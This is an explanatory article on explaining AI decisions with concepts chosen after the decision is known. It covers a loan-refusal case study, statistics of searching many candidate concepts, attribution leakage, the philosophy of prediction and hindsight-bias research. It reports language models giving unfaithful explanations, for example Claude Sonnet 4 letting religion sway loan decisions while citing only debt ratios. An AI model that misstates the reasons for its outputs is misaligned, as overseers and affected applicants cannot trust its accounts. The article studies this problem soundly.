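# Explaining AI decisions with concepts chosen after the decision is known, and the risk of rationalization

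## Who chooses the concepts in an explanation, and what they have seen

Explainable AI, also called interpretability, is the branch of computer science that tries to explain in human terms why an AI system produced a given output. Modern systems do not come with such an explanation. Engineers can inspect only a very large collection of numbers, so a person, or increasingly a second AI model, has to pick concepts such as "income" or "orange fins" and use them to explain the output. Very often, whoever picks the concepts already knows what the system decided. This makes it easy to find concepts that fit the decision, but they may not describe what produced it.

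The usual technical term, post-hoc explanation, is broader than the practice discussed here, which is choosing concepts after the decision is known. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for language-processing models, uses the term for any method that explains a model after its training. (In an intrinsic method, by contrast, the model's own design supplies the explanation.) A post-hoc explanation can therefore use concepts chosen after training by someone who has not yet seen any of the model's decisions.

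### One refusal, two lists

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe a 34-year-old loan applicant who rents, earns $92,000 a year and wants to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The applicant has a credit grade of B and no default on record. Pratama and Tseng's credit-scoring system, built on a public set of 32,581 applications, put the probability of default at 94%, above their chosen cutoff of about 36%. Suppose the lender therefore refuses the loan.

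Two models could each list the concepts for explaining the refusal. One is given only the application form. It might list income, loan size, loan size relative to income, purpose, housing, age, credit grade and earlier defaults. This list doesn't indicate whether any item counted for or against the applicant.

The other gets the form and the result, which is the version Pratama and Tseng ran. They gave a small language model, phi-2, the application, the 94% figure, the risk band "HIGH" and the four factors that had affected the result most, including whether each had raised or lowered the risk, and asked for a short explanation. The model produced a fluent text that attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income, housing and venture purpose. Pratama and Tseng then checked it against two standard attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, which give each input a signed number for its share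 in a prediction. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the system's behavior near the case. By those numbers, age, income and purpose had all *lowered* this applicant's risk. The text also omitted the size of the loan, which had raised the risk nearly three times as much as anything else.

The credit-scoring system is the target model, the AI system whose decision needs explaining. Whoever draws up a list of concepts is the proposer, and the list is the vocabulary, the set of concepts the explanation can use. The check against SHAP and LIME is the scorer, the model or procedure that grades how well an explanation fits. Scorers have faults too, so Pratama and Tseng call an attribution "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it". SHAP and LIME, for example, shared eight of their ten leading factors but ranked them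 in a different order, and LIME's top factor was eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

One case with one small model cannot establish that knowing the result misled phi-2, and nobody ran a version in which phi-2 did not see the result. Pratama and Tseng blame the model's prior beliefs: venture lending is speculative, young borrowers are risky, and high income is good. Those beliefs fit what the text says about purpose and perhaps age, but not income, since a belief that high income is good should have pushed the text toward lower risk. A model fitting its explanation to the verdict "HIGH" would present every factor it mentioned as a reason for high risk, as phi-2's text does.

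### Four levels of exposure

Exposure means what the proposer has seen, which at minimum is the inputs. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied language models acting as loan officers. They showed a proposer 30 of their 2,500 synthetic applications, without any of the decisions, and asked which concepts might sway a decision. The candidates included gender, religion, command of English and the formality of the writing. The researchers then tested each concept by adding it to applications or removing it and comparing the target model's decisions. A proposer that hasn't seen the decisions cannot tailor its concepts to them, but it can easily fail to think of the real cause.

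In image classification, the proposer is usually also given the class names, which are the possible answers. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognizing each class. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that scores a set of concepts and then decides from those scores alone. The earlier *Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), used concepts that people specified. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a sample answer for "goldfish" in its request: a bright orange color, a small round body, a long flowing tail, a small mouth and orange fins. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) still uses the same wording, with GPT-4. If a proposer were asked about loans in this way, it would presumably list the marks of a typical refused applicant: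 low income, earlier defaults and heavy debts. It would have no information about the 34-year-old or about how the target model treats any applicant.

A proposer may instead see how some part of the target model responds. A neural network represents each input as long lists of numbers, called activations. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the space of those numbers, that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network with two layers. The first layer turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of strengths *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. The second rebuilds the original as a weighted sum, *x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a fixed direction. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the list accurately with few nonzero strengths,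 so nearly all of them are zero for any given input, and each direction becomes a candidate feature. The rebuilt activations lose much of the original information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

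A direction has no name, so somebody must read the texts on which the feature is strongest and write a feature label, a short description such as "mentions of self-employment". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a way of turning activations directly into text, counts sparse autoencoders among the earlier tools whose output still needs interpreting. A proposer can write labels without knowing whether the lender refused anybody, but it has still seen the result it must explain, which is the activations themselves.

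Lastly, the proposer may see the decision itself, as phi-2 did. So does any chatbot that a user asks why a bank turned down an application, and so does a model that explains its own answer, since it is both target model and proposer. Some careful research methods also show the proposer the decision. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an investigator model reads 30 responses to each prompt and picks out odd behavior. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt to find out what causes that behavior.

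A proposer is decision-blind if it has not seen the target model's decisions, as when it sees only inputs or class names. A proposer that labels features may also be technically decision-blind, but this means little when the feature itself is what is being explained.

### Rationalization, two biases and leakage

People often use these words for each other. The loan case pulls them apart.

A rationalization makes a decision look reasonable without reporting what produced it. Phi-2's text is one example. Arcuschin and colleagues give a clearer one, in which Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. It rejected one, calling the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not mention religion in either explanation.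 A single flipped pair could be chance, but across 2,500 applications the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes similar work by Turpin and colleagues, in which language models relied on hidden cues and left them out of their written reasoning.

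In language-processing research, "rationalization" has also been a neutral term for producing an explanation after a prediction, without implying that the explanation is false. "Rationale" can be neutral too. For example, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes the ERASER benchmark, in which models predict from extracted rationales alone to test whether those passages are sufficient for the decision. Below, "rationalization" always has the critical sense.

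Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Suppose a loan officer learns that an application was refused and says anyone could have seen it coming. Even if she is right that the size of the loan caused the refusal, she is overestimating how confident she would have been the day before.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or weigh evidence in favor of a hypothesis one already holds, does not require knowing the outcome. An officer convinced that lenders dislike venture loans collects refused venture loans and never looks up the approved ones. A decision-blind proposer can do the same. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a reason to keep this bias separate from reasoning after the fact. On questions where language models held strong beliefs, they mostly gave the same answer with and without written reasoning,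 which researchers often take as a sign that the reasoning came after the conclusion. But unfaithful reasoning was more likely where beliefs were weak. Reasoning after the fact and unfaithful reasoning may be connected only through confirmation bias.

Leakage is information about the answer that reaches an explanation or a concept score by a route other than the concept's meaning. Suppose a model has to mark each loan application for "unstable income" and is shown which ones the lender refused. It may mark the refused ones more harshly, and the marks will then predict refusals well even if income had little to do with them. In machine learning, the term also covers cases where information about the answer is present in the data. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, deleted everything that the lender had recorded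 after granting a loan, since such entries can reveal how the loan turned out. A cruder problem is a concept that merely repeats the answer, such as "poor credit risk". *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* discards concepts that are too similar to the class names.

### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what drove the decision, while plausibility is how satisfying people find the explanation. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* credits the formal distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a fluent, persuasive explanation can still miss the computations that influenced the output. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers have to measure faithfulness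 by proxies, which rest on differing assumptions.

A faithful explanation can also look odd. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer finance regulator's official commentary on refusal notices, requires a lender that uses a scoring system to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how a car's age relates to credit. The lender also may not leave out any principal reason, a requirement that Phi-2's text would fail because it does not mention the size of the loan.

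Geng and colleagues measured how much plausible reasons can differ from the actual ones. They trained two credit models on 39,239 real loans with 24 factors each. One was a logistic regression, which adds up the factors' contributions, so the true contributions are known exactly. Three language models (GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded) then received about 500 applications, with each loan's predicted risk and eventual outcome, and named the four most important factors. Without worked examples, their lists overlapped with the credit models' own by 6% to 23% on average. Picking four factors at random would give about 17%, which is better than three of the six pairings of language model and credit model achieved. With two worked examples, the best result rose to 52%.

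Geng and colleagues suspect that the language models fell back on general beliefs about credit, which seems likely. The experiment cannot show whether giving the proposers the outcome helped or hurt, because all of them received it.

### Finding a hypothesis and testing it

An explanation can be true even if somebody thought of it after learning the decision. Whether the size of the loan caused the refusal depends on the target model, not on how anyone thought of that concept. A proposer who knows the decision may even have better ideas than one who does not.

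*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a loan refusal that was explained correctly after the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the strongest factor was the length of the requested loan, 48 months against an average of around 18 among approved applicants. Every value, direction and rank in its text matched the SHAP attributions it had been given, so it was translating an explanation more than proposing one. Geng and colleagues found language models just as dependable in that role: given the true ranking, they copied it with one error in 3,000 outputs. Having the main factors does not guarantee an accurate explanation, however, as Phi-2 showed when it was given its top four. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) seems right that explanations drawn from an already trained model can succeed in principle, but that standard practice does not guarantee that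 they do.

Choosing a concept after the decision is known changes which evidence counts. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the discovery of a hypothesis from its justification. If the refusal prompted the concept, the concept's fit with that refusal is weak support, because the proposer was looking for something that fit. Sharkey and colleagues regard any description of a network's parts as a hypothesis until it has yielded good predictions about the network's behavior, and they complain that their field has commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions. Karvonen and colleagues keep the two separate by relying on the measured results of their prompt edits and not treating the investigator's written explanation as ground truth, however compelling it is.

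There are several ways to test "size of the loan" as an explanation. A counterfactual edit changes one aspect of the input and reruns the target model to see whether the decision changes. Here, it would cut the request from $92,000 to $30,000 and keep the applicant's details the same. The loan's share of income is a separate entry in the data, so it has to change as well. A held-out test uses cases that were not used to choose the concepts, in this case other applicants with large loans. A null control runs an explanation known to be empty, such as random concepts or a shuffled label, through the same scorer. If the empty explanation scores as well as the real one, the score is not evidence for the real one.

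*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that a language model's explanation of a human choice should also outperform one from a narrator that learns the decision and then writes reasons for it. One way to detect such a narrator is to withhold the decision or swap it. For example, phi-2 could be told that the lender approved the 34-year-old's loan. If it explains the approval just as smoothly from the same income, rented home and venture, then the smoothness of its first account was not evidence about the target model.

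## What the mathematics says about choosing concepts after the result

A proposer that knows the decisions and has enough concepts to choose from will find some that fit them, whether or not those concepts influenced the target model. The number of concepts needed can be calculated with simple probability and is surprisingly small.

### Twenty loans and two hundred empty concepts

Suppose a lender's target model has decided 20 loan applications, and a proposer has a vocabulary of 200 yes/no concepts for explaining the refusals. A separate fair coin flip determines whether each concept applies to each applicant, so the concepts are unrelated to the decisions. A concept matches a decision if it applies to an applicant the lender refused or does not apply to one the lender approved. Each concept therefore has an even chance of matching each decision, however many applicants the lender refused.

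If the proposer has to explain only one refusal, such as the 34-year-old's, about 100 of the 200 concepts will fit, so fitting a single decision is weak evidence.

A proposer who can try 200 empty concepts will probably find one that matches at least 16 of 20 decisions by luck. Twenty coin flips can come out in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely ways. Of these, 4,845 give exactly 16 matches, 1,140 give 17, 190 give 18, 20 give 19, and one gives 20. The total is 6,196, so the probability that a single empty concept matches at least 16 decisions is 0.0059, or about 1 in 169. If the 200 concepts are independent of each other, the chance that all of them fall short is (1 − 0.0059)²⁰⁰, or about 31%, which leaves a 69% chance that at least one matches 16 or more. The proposer can then truthfully report a concept that agrees with the lender at least 80% of the time. Anyone who sees only that concept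 and calculates the probability of such agreement by luck will get 0.0059, when the right answer is 0.69.

If the proposer can also decide afterwards which way a concept counts, the chance of finding at least one impressive concept rises to about 91%, because four matches or fewer are then as useful as 16 or more. For example, "rents a home" could be presented as a reason to refuse someone or to approve them.

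On 20 new applications, the winning concept still has a 50% chance of matching each decision, so its expected number of matches is 10, and about three times in four it will match between 8 and 12. A concept that really does agree with the target model 80% of the time would again be expected to match 16. A held-out test can be fairly lenient because it tests only one concept. Matching 15 out of 20 is enough to meet the usual 5% standard, since an empty concept matches 15 or more with probability 0.021.

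Now let one of the 200 concepts be real in this sense, and the other 199 empty. The real one has a 63% chance of matching at least 16 of the original decisions, but the empty ones will on average contribute 1.2 concepts that do as well. About two thirds of the concepts that look good will therefore be empty. If they must also match 15 of 20 new decisions, only about 5% of the survivors will be. (Even a survivor may not be a cause. Loan size relative to income could pass because it tends to go with loan size, and separating them takes a counterfactual edit.)

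### Correcting for the size of the search

If the number of candidates tried is known, a standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by that number. For a 5% risk and 200 candidates, the probability of a concept's result arising by luck must be at most 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. The probability of getting 17 or more matches out of 20 by luck is 0.0013, which is too high. For 18 or more it is 0.00020, so the proposer needs at least 18.

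| Candidates tried | Matches needed out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 15 |
| 3–8 | 16 |
| 9–38 | 17 |
| 39–248 | 18 |
| 249–2,496 | 19 |
| 2,497–52,428 | 20 |
| More than 52,428 | No score is enough |

The correction does not require the candidates to be independent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The 69% figure, however, assumes independence. If the 200 concepts were really 10 concepts, each worded 20 ways, the chance of a lucky winner would be only about 6%, and a bar of 18 would be stricter than necessary.

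The same problem occurs outside AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts a case that the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1959. Researchers compared many infant training experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. They found several high correlations, but they had compared so many pairs that some were likely to occur by chance.

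Kish could see that the researchers had tried many pairs. A language model that explains a refusal by "speculative venture purpose" leaves no list of the other concepts it considered. If asked how many there were, it will generate an answer, but that answer is not a record of the search. The model may not have tried candidates one at a time. Having the decisions in its prompt makes it more likely to produce words that fit them, so the selection happens inside the computation, where nobody can count the rejected concepts. The count would also have to include concepts that the model would have offered if the decisions had been different.

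Correcting for everything the model might have written is surely too harsh. With 10,000 words there are 100 million possible two-word phrases, far beyond the bottom row of the table, so no concept could pass on 20 cases. But a language model draws on a good deal of information about lending and doesn't pick phrases at random. The right number to correct for lies somewhere between one and 100 million, and there is no good way to find it. The number matters less with more data, since a concept that matched 81 of 100 decisions would pass even after a correction for all 100 million phrases. If a system records its candidates before testing them, their number determines which row of the table applies.

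### Leaving out the evidence against

The coin-flip concepts were irrelevant, but knowing the answer can also spoil an explanation made entirely of relevant facts, because whoever picks the facts can leave out those that point the other way. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, showed this for attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME. They call a method *class-dependent* if the scores it gives the inputs depend on which answer it is explaining, so that the scores *e*(*x*, *c*) for an input *x* and answer *c* differ from *e*(*x*, *c*′) for some other answer *c*′. SHAP and LIME are both class-dependent. The explanation then consists of the top-scoring inputs, for instance the top tenth.

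Suppose first that the method knows the true outcome, such as whether a borrower eventually defaulted. Jethani and colleagues prove that a few selected inputs can then appear to predict the outcome better than all the inputs together. In their example, one input, *x*₁, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the other, *x*₂, is always ½. The probability that the outcome is "yes" is the average of the two, so if *x*₁ is 0.2, it is 35%. The method shows only the input that makes the actual outcome look more likely. If the outcome was "yes", it shows *x*₂, which reveals nothing, so the reader puts the chance of "yes" at 50%. If the outcome was "no", it shows *x*₁, and the reader correctly puts the chance of "no" at 65%. Either way, the reader gives the actual outcome at least as high a probability as someone who sees both inputs would. The reader seems to predict better with one input than with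 two only because the choice of input leaks the outcome.

A method that works from the input alone cannot do this on average, because no processing of the input can add information about the outcome. This is a basic result of information theory called the data processing inequality. The same limit applies to a method that knows the target model's decision but not the true outcome, since the decision is itself computed from the input. Geng and colleagues gave their language models both each loan's predicted risk and its eventual outcome. The outcome is the more dangerous of the two because it can carry information that the input lacks.

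The protection holds only on average, however. Jethani and colleagues also prove that, for some methods and some inputs,

*F*(*y* = *ŷ* | *x*_top) > *F*(*y* = *ŷ* | *x*),

where *F* is the true probability, *ŷ* is the predicted class and *x*_top is the part of the input that the explanation shows. In words, the predicted class looks likelier from the explanation than from the full input.

Their proof uses an example that can be restated in terms of loans. Suppose 80% of applicants have a steady job and, independently, 50% have other debts. An application can end in approval, referral to a loan officer or refusal. Applicants with a steady job and no other debts are certain to be approved. Everyone else has a 50% chance of approval, a 25% chance of referral and a 25% chance of refusal. The predicted class is therefore always approval. The explanation shows one fact about the applicant. If they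 have a steady job, it shows that; otherwise, it shows whether they have other debts.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | True chance of approval | Chance judging by the fact shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, debts | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| Job, no debts | 40% | 100% | 75% |
| No job, debts | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| No job, no debts | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The last row is troubling because a reader told that the applicant has no debts reasons that most people without debts have a job and get approved. A reader who knew how the method chose its facts would realize that it mentions debts only when there is no job and arrive at the correct 50%. The 75% in the top row, by contrast, is a fair average over everybody with a job, though it is too high for those with debts and too low for the rest.

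This proof uses a method built for the purpose, so it shows that such a method can exist but not how much ordinary methods mislead people. Jethani and colleagues therefore tested ten methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. When the methods were given the true outcome, many of the class-dependent ones scored better with a fraction of the inputs than with the full input. Error in the scoring model could explain some of this excess. But the excess was smaller for methods that provably cannot leak, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

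When the methods were given only the predicted class, the results were mixed. Jethani and colleagues compared them with distribution-aware methods, which favor inputs that preserve the probabilities of *all* the answers. Formally, they favor inputs that keep *F*(*y* | *x*_top) close to *F*(*y* | *x*), as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distribution-aware methods did better on average for the heart recordings and the retinal photographs, and slightly worse for the discharge summaries.

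The theorems also concern predicting the true outcome. They give less assurance if the scorer measures how well an explanation lets someone guess the target model's *decision*. Jethani and colleagues point out that some earlier methods learned to encode the answer in their choice of inputs, regardless of what those inputs contained. A proposer could do the same by mentioning housing for every refusal and age for every approval. Concept scores can also encode the answer in a similar way.

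### Trying to measure rationalization directly

*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerical measure of how far an explanation is worked out backward from the result. The measure, *explanatory inversion*, is the degree to which an explanation method relies on the model's output when assigning importance to inputs. It is greatest when the attributions do not change with the input and smallest when they do not change with the output.

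Their inversion score has two parts. Reliance, *R*, uses the correlation between the change in an input's attribution and the change in the model's output when somebody alters that input. Faithfulness, *F* (no relation to the probability above), takes the effect of removing each input and averages these effects, giving more weight to inputs with higher attributions:

*F* = Σ *a*ⱼ |*M*(*x*) − *M*(*x* without *j*)| / Σ |*a*ⱼ|,

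where *a*ⱼ is the attribution of input *j* and *M* is the model. The inversion score combines the two parts as

IS = √((*R*² + (1 − *F*)²) / 2).

An ideal explanation has *R* = 0 and *F* = 1, which gives a score of 0. Pure inversion has *R* = 1 and *F* = 0, which gives a score of 1.

Tan and colleagues tested the score by training models on artificial data and then adding a false clue, correlated with the answer, to the test data only. In one task, a network had to tell squares from circles, and the researchers put a bright pixel in the corner of every square. In another, a language model had to spot sentences containing "apple" or "banana", and they inserted words such as "peach" into 95% of those sentences. They reasoned that a good explanation should ignore the clue because the model had not learned to use it. The clue raised the inversion score in all 15 combinations of model and explanation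 method, by an average of 13 percentage points.

The design is attractive, but the measure has serious problems, beginning with the meaning of *R*. Just below its definition, Tan and colleagues write that a higher *R* means less inversion, but in the formula for IS, a higher *R* means more. Their published numbers follow the formula. For SHAP on a random forest, an *R* of 8.7% and an *F* of 67.3% give the reported IS of 24%. If a higher *R* did mean less inversion, the formula would need 1 − *R* instead, and the result would be about 69%.

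The appendix instead defines *R* as *one minus* the correlation. That definition fits the results for simple linear models, where attributions should follow the output almost perfectly and Tan and colleagues report an *R* of zero. But under it, a low "reliance on outputs" means that the attributions closely track changes in the output, roughly the opposite of what the name suggests. Both parts of the score would then penalize an explanation for failing to reflect what happens when the input changes. Such a failure is ordinary unfaithfulness and doesn't show whether anybody reasoned backward.

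*F* has its own difficulty. Suppose removing either of two inputs lowers the output by 0.3, and the explanation correctly gives each an attribution of 0.3. By the printed formula, *F* is 0.3, not 1, and even with *R* at zero this flawless explanation gets an inversion score of about 0.5. (Tan and colleagues report an *F* of 100% for several linear models, so they may have rescaled it in some way that the formula leaves out.)

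The false clue is also open to doubt. Occlusion, one of the methods tested, defines an input's attribution as the change in output when that input is removed, so the bright pixel's attribution is zero if the target model ignores it. Integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to the input, and the usual versions of SHAP also give zero in that case. If these methods highlight the pixel, then the most likely reason is that the network responds to it. A network can respond to a bright corner pixel even if its training data contained none. The explanation may then be faithful to a model whose output the clue has distorted.

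Tan and colleagues also offer a remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, which changes each input slightly several times and shrinks any attribution that is unstable. They report that it reduces inversion by 1.8% on average. That figure is how many percentage points the remedy takes off the increase caused by the false clue, averaged over tables, images and text. Averaged over the 15 combinations instead, the increase fell from 12.9 points to 11.4, though it grew in four of them. The inversion score itself fell by more, about 8 points without the clue. But their proof that the remedy lowers *R* fails under the appendix's own definition of *R* as one minus the correlation, because they argue that the correlation falls, which would raise *R*.

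Tan and colleagues ask a good question, but their score does not yet answer it, because an explanation of a decision *should* change when the decision changes. A test for rationalization has to vary the decision and its causes separately to see which of them the explanation changes with.

### Does it matter that the concept came second?

Philosophers of science have argued for centuries about whether data support a hypothesis less if somebody built the hypothesis to fit them. They call such a fit *accommodation*. A fit that nobody built in is called *prediction*, even if the data are old. On the usual account, Einstein did not use the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit to construct general relativity, so the theory counts as predicting it. Predictivism is the view that prediction provides better support than accommodation. Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*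 (1988) lists Leibniz, Whewell and Kuhn among its supporters, and Mill and Keynes among its opponents.

Data can support a hypothesis built to fit them. Suppose someone counts 12 refusals among the 20 applications and concludes that the lender refused 60% of them. The conclusion was bound to fit the data, and it is also certainly true. The most extreme form of predictivism holds that such data give no support, and Ronald Giere argued that they never had a chance of refuting the hypothesis. Deborah Mayo, who uses a similar example with the average test score of a class, identifies the mistake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a procedure that guarantees a fit whatever the data are is damaging only if it also guarantees a fit when the hypothesis is false. Counting refusals doesn't have this problem, but searching 200 concepts for a good match does, since the search will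 usually produce one even if every concept is empty.

At the other extreme, Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some reason for it, and that this reason strengthens the hypothesis, while a lucky guess gains nothing from having come first. This argument has some merit. If an experienced loan officer names loan size before seeing any decisions, her experience supports that choice, and it would support it just as much if she had named it afterwards.

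But whether a hypothesis came before or after the data can be informative when the reasons behind it are hidden. Maher imagines someone who watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the 100th. Someone else writes down all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Both have the same hypothesis and the same data, yet almost anyone would rather bet with the second person. A run of 99 lucky guesses is so improbable that she must have some reliable method, even if nobody can say what it is. Marc Lange replied with a variation in which the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The person who only watched then seems just as trustworthy, because the pattern is obvious. In Lange's view, prediction mattered in the original case only as a sign that the results were not arbitrary.

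This is *weak* predictivism, the view that prediction is better than accommodation only because it indicates some other advantage. Its defenders disagree about what that advantage is. Peter Lipton thought it was the absence of fudging. A scientist who has to accommodate an awkward fact may force it into the theory, as the defenders of phlogiston did when they gave it negative weight to explain why some substances got heavier as they burned. Other scientists could in principle see the fudge by examining the theory, but Lipton thought people are poor judges of their own fudges, so it helps to know that there was no opportunity for one. Knowing this seems even more useful with language models, which can make a forced explanation read as smoothly as a natural one.

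Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already seen, is defective only when its methods fail to guard against overfitting, which is fitting the accidents in the data along with the pattern. They imagine two scientists. Penny forms her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before forming hers. If both arrive at the same theory, Penny's successful prediction gives no extra reason to believe it. If nobody knows what the theories are or how the scientists reached them, her success is a reason to trust her theory more than Annie's, because a theory that had overfitted the first part of the data would probably have failed on the rest.

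When both theories are available for inspection, Hitchcock and Sober compare them by a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. It estimates how well a model will predict as

log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. A more flexible model has to fit better to earn the same score. Their general point applies directly to the 20 loans, but this particular formula would not catch the problem. Each of the 200 concepts is equally simple, so *k* is the same for all of them and the formula just picks the best match. The flexibility is in the size of the vocabulary, which is what the Bonferroni correction penalizes.

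John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), denies that the order of theory and evidence matters at all. In his account, what matters is whether the data were needed to specify part of the theory. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. The bands then support that particular wavelength, but only for someone who already has other evidence that light is a wave. Similarly, "Some concept in this vocabulary explains the refusals" doesn't specify which concept. If the 20 decisions are used to choose "venture purpose", they support that choice only to the extent that there was independent reason to think the vocabulary contained the right concept.

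Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, makes a case for accommodation, observing that a scientist who already has a hypothesis has a motive to fake the data, while one who builds the hypothesis afterwards does not. He regards this as compatible with weak predictivism, since prediction and accommodation guard against different faults. For loan decisions, the target model's record is hard to tamper with. But somebody also has to label which applicants have, say, "unstable income", and a proposer that has already committed to that concept should not do the labelling.

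The 200 coin flips support weak predictivism, roughly in Hitchcock and Sober's version, and count against any view on which timing matters in itself. If the proposer writes its 200 concepts before the lender decides anything, and someone later picks the one that matches best, the chance of an impressive but empty winner is still 69%, so hiding the decisions from the proposer doesn't reduce it. But the sealed list shows how many concepts were tried, so anyone can look up the bar of 18. A winner that clears that bar is good evidence even though somebody chose it for its fit. When a language model has seen the decisions, there is usually no such count. In that case, the fact that the concept came after the decisions is a good reason to give its fit little weight until it has matched decisions the model had not seen.

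## Experiments on people and language models who know the outcome

With enough concepts to choose from, a proposer can fit any set of decisions even if its judgment is sound. But knowing an outcome also changes which facts people consider important, and they have trouble undoing the change when asked to. Language models behave similarly in some experiments, although few of these involve anything like choosing concepts.

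### Hindsight in people

The standard experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975 and were reprinted as Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short passages about unfamiliar events, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence about how the war ended, and each group got a different ending: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Only one ending was true. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

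Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students gave an ending a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. In one version, the probability of a British victory rose from 34% to 57%.

The students also rated how relevant each of the passage's 12 facts was to the outcome on a seven-point scale. This part of the experiment most resembles choosing a vocabulary. The table lists the four facts with the highest average ratings in three of the groups.

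| Ending the students read | Four facts they rated most relevant |
|---|---|
| None | The Gurkhas had only 12,000 men; the British governor-general had decided to deal with them once and for all; one British commander escaped the early defeats; the Gurkhas were brave and the terrain suited them |
| British victory | British officers learned caution after sharp reverses; the enemy was hard to find in the mountains; troops and animals suffered from heat and cold; the Gurkhas would not give up their land claims |
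| Gurkha victory | The campaign began without glory; troops and animals suffered from heat and cold; the Gurkhas had only 12,000 men; the Gurkhas had been raiding Bengal |

The students who read no ending and those who read that the British won shared none of their top four facts. Each group had fewer than 20 students, so the exact order of the facts is unreliable, but the ratings depended significantly on the reported ending in all six versions of the experiment.

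Some of this change may be legitimate. A report that the British won is evidence about the war, and someone who believes it may be right to conclude that the officers' new caution mattered. Fischhoff asked another 80 students, who also read an ending, to answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than the uninformed students did, which was not significantly better than the 10.8-point gap without this instruction. Their relevance ratings also stayed skewed. Those who read of a British victory believed they would have seen the importance of the officers' caution without knowing the outcome. When 94 more students tried to predict the answers of *other* students who did not know the ending, the gap was 8.7 points.

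The students who knew the ending also reported relying less on the passage and more on outside knowledge than the uninformed students did. In the last experiment they offered more reasons for their answers, though this doesn't show that their reasons were better. Fischhoff suggests that people who know what happened find it easier to decide where to look for reasons and what to accept as one.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to disregard the outcome. With 890 participants, they found a bias of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider medium-sized. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and Seda, Fatori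 and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over 50 years, so the failures are probably stronger evidence against this procedure than against the bias itself.

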